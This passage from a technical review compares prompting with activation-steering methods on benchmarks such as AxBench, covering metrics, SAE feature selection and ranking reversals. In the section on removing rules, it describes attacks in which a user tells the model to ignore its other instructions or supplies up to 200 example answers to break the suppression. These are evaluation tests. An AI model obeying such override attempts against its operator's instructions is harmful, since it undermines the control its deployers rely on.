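A single prompt shows what prompting achieves at one concept score. It doesn't show how much damage a milder or more insistent prompt would do. Guessing the rest of the curve from that point could favour either prompting or the method it is compared with.

Researchers could produce a trade-off curve for prompting by writing a series of prompts that range from mild to insistent. They would fix the wording in advance and run every prompt on the same instructions as the steering methods. They would then plot the results by measured concept score rather than by intended strength, because a more forceful prompt can produce less of the concept.

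SteerScope's two prompts are a small step in this direction. The custom prompt asks for references to the concept, while the fixed instruction demands related content even if it makes no sense. The table compares them with A-PSR on the larger model, using the same 50 text concepts. All scores are changes from the unsteered model.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
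| Custom prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed instruction | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Prompting can therefore exceed the custom prompt's concept score, and even slightly exceed A-PSR's. A user could mix the two prompts by choosing one at random for each request, which puts the average scores on a straight line between those of the two prompts. Using the fixed instruction for about 88% of requests would match A-PSR's concept gain, with a relevance loss of 0.46 and a slight improvement in fluency. At that concept gain, A-PSR keeps responses much closer to the request, but the mixture produces more fluent text. A better-written insistent prompt might do better than the mixture. These figures also leave out the other nine side effects.

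On the smaller model, where the fixed instruction did worse than the custom prompt, the two don't form a useful curve. A study would need more than two wordings to be reasonably sure of covering the range. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* used ten prompt templates, but it picked one at random for each output and reported the average, which again gives a single point. The templates also weren't written to differ in intensity.

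Adding steering to a prompt gives another kind of curve, which starts at the prompt-only result, where the steering strength is zero. In Heyman and Vandeputte's formatting test, Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of the instructions with the prompt alone, with a coherence of 94.8. Adding S-PSR at a strength of 1 raised instruction-following to 93.1% and lowered coherence to 94.6.

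## Cases in which the scoring choice changed the winner

The ranking of two methods can reverse when a study compares them at a different quality level or changes the task, the length of the answers or the wording of the concepts. AxBench is the usual reference point for such changes because many later studies reuse its results or try to revise them.

### What AxBench found

The table gives the average overall steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, for six of AxBench's methods. Each average covers the four sets of concepts, two for each Gemma model.

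| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, with a trained edit | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Weights, through a small trained addition | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, with one trained vector | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations, with a vector computed from examples | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Activations, with a feature chosen by its label | 0.165 |

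AxBench also tests detection, the ability to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. The detection score is the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher activation than a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Methods that were good at detection did not always steer well. Difference in means was among the best at detection but scored only 0.239 at steering. When Wu and colleagues chose each SAE feature by how well it separated labelled examples, instead of by its published label, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

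*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, found a similar split between steering and detection. It introduced a training method called Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), which uses pairs of responses, one with the concept and one without. Training makes the response with the concept more likely than the other when steering is on, and less likely when steering is reversed. On the Gemma-2 models, vectors trained this way steered better than vectors trained only to imitate the responses with the concept, but they were worse at detection, so ranking the vectors by detection would have picked the worse ones for steering.

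HyperSteer now ranks just above prompting on the public AxBench leaderboard kept by Wu and colleagues, with an average score of 0.917 to 0.894. The averages cover different tests because HyperSteer has results for only two of the four concept sets. On those two, prompting averages 0.903, which reduces HyperSteer's lead from 0.023 to 0.014.

The same problem affects a leaderboard entry that filters SAE features before steering. Its average of 0.508 covers only the larger Gemma model. ReFT-r1 averages 0.543 on all four sets but 0.516 on the larger model's two, so the two methods score nearly the same where both have results. On that model, the filtered features score about three times as high as the unfiltered ones, which suggests that AxBench's low SAE score is due more to the choice of features than to SAEs in general.

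### Adjustable strength and longer answers

AxBench tested LoReFT and LoRA without an adjustable strength. In the RePS study, Wu and colleagues added one to both methods and chose its value for each concept, as AxBench does for steering vectors. They also varied the strength at random during training. The table compares their results with AxBench's. Its columns are the four concept sets, named after the model and layer they come from.

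| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT in AxBench | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoReFT with adjustable strength | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 |
| LoRA trained with RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 |
| Single vector trained with RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |

LoReFT went from a tie with prompting to a lead of about 0.06 points on the smaller model, but did worse than before on the larger one. The new training procedure and a new search for training settings may account for some of both changes, so the results don't show the effect of the adjustable strength alone.

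The smaller model's results also depend on a limit of 128 tokens per answer. When Wu and colleagues prompted several Gemma models at different answer lengths, scores rose with length for almost all of them, and the average was highest at 768 tokens. They kept the 128-token limit for Gemma-2 to stay comparable with AxBench, and used 768 tokens for the newer Gemma-3 models. On the 12-billion- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 models, prompting scored 1.486 and 1.547, while the best RePS method scored 1.230 and 1.269.

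Steering's lead over prompting on Gemma-2-2B was therefore measured at a response length that probably lowers prompting's scores. Longer answers might also help steering, or give it more chances to go wrong, but the length test covered only prompting and only three concepts. Scores also rose when the researchers trained vectors on responses without an end marker, and they suspect that the judge gives long answers higher scores simply for being long.

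AxBench's choice of instructions probably also favours prompting. For a mathematics concept, the training instructions come from mathematics datasets, but the test instructions are general requests. A trained method therefore has to apply what it learned to a different kind of request, a difficulty that prompting avoids because it involves no training. The researchers found that scores differed a lot between text, code and mathematics concepts, and they replaced the training instructions for the Gemma-3 models.

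### Better SAE features, or easier concepts

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark published *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They steered Gemma-2-9B with SAE features and scored far above AxBench's SAE result and close to its LoRA result, but still below prompting.

Their main change was to the labels. AxBench used labels that a language model had written after looking at texts that activate each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They used 11 of its forums, including cooking, law and sports. The matching works as follows:

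1. For each post, measure the share of tokens on which a feature is active.
2. Predict that the post is about the feature's topic if that share exceeds a threshold.
3. Compare the predictions with each tag, using a score that combines how many of the predicted posts have the tag and how many of the tagged posts the feature finds.
4. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seem to have little influence on the model's output.
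5. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

The score in the third step gives false matches a heavy penalty. For a tag on 1% of posts, one false match counts about as much as ten missed posts. The researchers think this helps because users often leave out tags for a post's secondary topics, so a feature that reacts to a passing mention can be marked wrong when it is right. The penalty favours features that are active only when a post is clearly about the topic.

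The researchers adjusted the pipeline using seven forums and one of the two layers they steered. They held back the other layer and four more forums to check whether they had overfitted the pipeline.

They also changed the scoring by choosing strengths through cross-validation. They present choosing a separate strength for each feature as new, but AxBench already chose one for each concept. In the RePS study, Wu and colleagues describe this as AxBench's original procedure and plot the distribution of the best strengths, which would make no sense if all concepts had shared one. The new strength selection therefore differs from AxBench's in using a different grid and more responses per choice.

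A control run suggests that the new scoring contributed little to the gain. The researchers scored 100 randomly chosen features in their own setup, with the old labels, and got results largely consistent with AxBench's. If these features went through the same cross-validation, as the description suggests, a better choice of steering strength can't explain the gain.

Better features explain part of the difference. The researchers compared features their pipeline selected with random ones, using the old labels for both, and the selected features steered better. They did so even without the filter for influence on the output, which added only a modest improvement.

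Easier concepts explain another part. The new labels are simple words such as "baseball", "alcohol" and "dinosaur", while AxBench's include descriptions such as "specific names and geographical locations, particularly related to legal cases". Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, although the prompting method had not changed. The 50-post minimum may also make the concepts easier, because it favours popular topics, which an SAE is more likely to have learned well.

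The LoRA score comes from AxBench and its harder concepts, and the researchers did not train LoRA on the new ones. Prompting improved with the easier labels, so LoRA might have improved too. This makes the comparison with LoRA less sound than the one with prompting, where both methods had the same labels and instructions.

With the new labels, steering came close to prompting on the concept rating, so most of the remaining gap must come from relevance and fluency. For example, when asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered with the "China" feature wrote a guide to Beijing. The answer got full marks for concept and 0 for relevance. The concept rating may also have been too strict with steering. When the researchers steered towards "cavalry", the model rewrote "The chicken is ready to eat" as a sentence about a hungry horse, and the judge gave it 0. The judge also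 gave 0 for "Spain" to code with a comment in Spanish. A prompted model is less likely to get such a zero because it can repeat the label.

The result is also limited to Gemma. The researchers tried the same approach on Llama-3.1-8B with another family of SAEs but could not steer it well.

### Adding a concept and removing one

All of these comparisons score how well a method adds a concept. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (June 2026) also tests how well a method removes one. Prompting and fine-tuning beat ITI, CAA and Linear AcT at adding concepts such as carrots or golf, but all three steering methods were better at keeping toxic language out.

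More than the direction of the task changed between the two tests:

- The first test covers 60 concrete topics, and the second only toxicity.
- The instructions in the second test, unlike the neutral ones in the first, aim to provoke toxic replies, so they work against a prompt that asks for politeness.
- Fine-tuning learned from plain sentences about the concept in the first test, and from toxic openings with harmless continuations in the second.
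- Separate ratings for fluency and relevance accompany the concept rating in the first test. In the second, the judge rates only whether the text is toxic.

The last difference alone could reverse a ranking. The table shows two invented methods whose toxic replies are fluent and on topic. A harmless reply gets 2 for the absence of toxicity, and a toxic one gets 0. The combined score is the harmonic mean of this score and the scores for relevance and fluency.

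| | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Polite reply on topic | 60% | 50% |
| Harmless words in a loop | 0% | 40% |
| Toxic reply | 40% | 10% |
| Average for absence of toxicity | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Average combined score | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Steering wins by a wide margin if only toxicity counts, and loses if the reply also has to be usable. It is hard to tell whether something like this happened in the real test, because the study took its fluency ratings from the first test and lacks many relevance ratings for the second. Fluency ratings for the detoxified replies would do much to settle the question. The researchers note that more carefully developed prompts might do better at removal.

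In the RePS study, Wu and colleagues score removal with a combined formula. They turn the concept rating $c$ around and leave relevance $r$ and fluency $f$ as they are:

$$S_{\text{removal}} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{2-c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

The score is still 0 if any term in the mean is 0. A fluent, relevant answer without the concept now gets 2, and a loop of harmless words gets 0. An unsteered model would do well on ordinary requests, because most of its answers lack the concept anyway. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite each request to ask for the concept, and tested whether a system prompt or a steering vector with negative strength could keep the concept out of the answer.

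With this score, prompting came first on all six combinations of model and concept set. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 1.447 and 1.431, compared with 1.100 and 0.834 for the RePS vectors. Steering is therefore not always better at removal.

The order of the methods changed when the researchers replaced the topics with 20 rules about form, such as using only capital letters or including a telephone number. The task was to stop the model from following a rule the user had requested. A program checked whether the output followed the rule, while a judge still rated relevance and fluency. In another test, the user also told the model to ignore its other instructions. The table gives the results for the Gemma-3 models.

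| Model and method | Topics | Rules | Rules, with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B, prompt before the request | 1.297 | 0.769 | 0.427 |
| 12B, prompt after the request | – | 0.815 | 0.171 |
| 12B, RePS vector | 1.035 | 1.104 | 0.870 |
| 27B, prompt before the request | 1.258 | 0.774 | 0.275 |
| 27B, prompt after the request | – | 0.815 | 0.135 |
| 27B, RePS vector | 1.031 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

The vector led on rules even without an attack. The attack lowered the prompts' scores much more than the vector's, which makes sense because a user can tell a model to disregard a sentence but not a change to its activations. In the published example of the attack, the user tells the model to ignore the instructions that follow, which may be why the prompt did worst when placed after the request. In another attack, on the 12-billion-parameter model, the user's message contained up to 200 examples of answers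 that follow the rule. Under that attack, a prompt placed after the request did about as well as the vector, and a prompt placed before the request did much worse.

The checking program may cause part of the switch between topics and rules. For the rule "separate paragraphs by double line breaks", it counts any answer with even one such break as following the rule. Almost every two-paragraph answer therefore scores 0 for removal, whatever method the researchers used to prevent the break. A few rules like this one lower the scores of all methods. The researchers also used the results without an attack to choose strengths for the attack test, so the attack results are the cleaner comparison.

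These findings are consistent with each other if a prompt's performance depends on how strongly the user's text conflicts with the instruction. A prompt does well when the user only asks for a topic, but badly when the user orders the model to ignore the prompt, and perhaps also when the whole request is written to provoke toxic language. No study has yet varied the strength of this conflict while keeping the concept and the scoring method the same.

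### Clamping and adding

In AxBench, adding an SAE feature's vector worked better than clamping the feature, although Anthropic had used clamping for its Golden Gate Bridge demonstration.

Experimenters later tried to reproduce that demonstration with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the Eiffel Tower. They searched a public collection of features for the tower, chose one in a middle layer and tested how strongly to add it. At the best strength, the model averaged 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for relevance and 0.78 for fluency, but its overall steering score was 0.44. The harmonic mean of the three averages is 1.00, so many individual answers must have failed on at least one rating. A system prompt that required a reference to the tower scored 1.67.

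The experimenters then clamped the feature at the same strength instead of adding it. The concept rating rose, and relevance and fluency did not fall. They had tuned the strength for addition, so the test did not favour clamping. They suspect that clamping counteracts other parts of the model that suppress the concept, but they did not test this.

Both comparisons used the same three ratings, so the formula doesn't explain the contradiction with AxBench. They differed in the model, the SAE, the judge, the answer length and how features were selected. One carefully chosen feature for a famous landmark may behave differently from the average of hundreds of automatically labeled features. *Steering LLMs?* supports this explanation, since it also used clamping and scored far above AxBench's SAE result. The low average for clamping in AxBench therefore doesn't rule out that clamping works better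 for well-chosen features.

The experimenters also lowered the temperature to 0.5 and added a mild repetition penalty, neither of which AxBench allowed. These changes made the steered answers more fluent and more relevant. Steering eight features for the tower at once gave only a slight further improvement, and prompting still did better.

### The reversals side by side

The table lists these cases and reversals from earlier sections. The last column gives a judgement on whether the change of metric is enough to explain the change in ranking.

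| What changed | Which ranking moved | Does the metric alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering score instead of detection score | SAE features chosen by detection fall slightly behind those chosen by label | Yes |
| Adjustable strength for LoReFT | LoReFT moves ahead of prompting on Gemma-2-2B | Unclear, since its training changed too |
| New SAE features and labels | SAEs rise from far below LoRA to about the same level | No, features and concepts changed |
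| Removing toxicity instead of adding topics | Steering moves ahead of prompting and fine-tuning | Unclear, since task, data and score all changed |
| Removing rules instead of topics | A RePS vector moves ahead of prompting on Gemma-3 | Unclear, since concepts and checks both changed |
| One landmark feature instead of AxBench's features | Clamping moves ahead of adding | No |
| Free text instead of multiple choice (Im and Li) | ITI moves ahead of CAA on three of seven behaviours | No, vectors and strengths changed too |
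| GPT-4o instead of DeepSeek as judge (Pan and colleagues) | Uncorrected classifier weights rise from eighth to second | Yes, though chance may contribute |
| Perplexity instead of judged fluency | Repetitive steering gains on fine-tuning | Yes |
| Win rate instead of average score in AxBench | Prompting moves ahead of LoReFT at one layer | Yes, but the gap is tiny |
| Minimum quality of 90 instead of 85 | Linear AcT moves ahead of CCS | Partly, since one trait drops out of an average |
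| Comparison at the prompt's coherence instead of 80 (Heyman and Vandeputte) | A trained vector moves ahead of difference in means on Qwen2.5-7B | Yes |
| Diversity added to the score (Appapogu and colleagues) | Difference in means moves ahead of prompting on Gemma-3-1B | Yes, but the gap is well within the noise |
| Wider side effects added to the overall score (Yang and colleagues) | A-PSR no longer has a clear lead over prompting | Yes |

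When a change of metric alone reversed the ranking of two methods, the methods often had similar scores or were good at different things. The SAEs rose the most in the table, mostly because the evaluations used different features and concepts.

When the task is to add a topic and the score combines concept, relevance and fluency, prompting has so far always beaten SAE features and difference-in-means vectors. This held for Gemma and Llama models, for short and longer answers, under different judges, with old and new feature labels, and whether researchers added or clamped the feature. But in Morise's tests, where the targets were types of discussion question rather than topics, tuned SAE steering beat the prompt in several cases.

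Prompting no longer leads trained interventions. LoReFT, LoRA and single vectors trained with RePS have all beaten it on the smaller Gemma-2 model, and A-PSR and HyperSteer have slightly higher overall scores on the larger one as well. Neither prompting nor steering has done better in all the removal tests.
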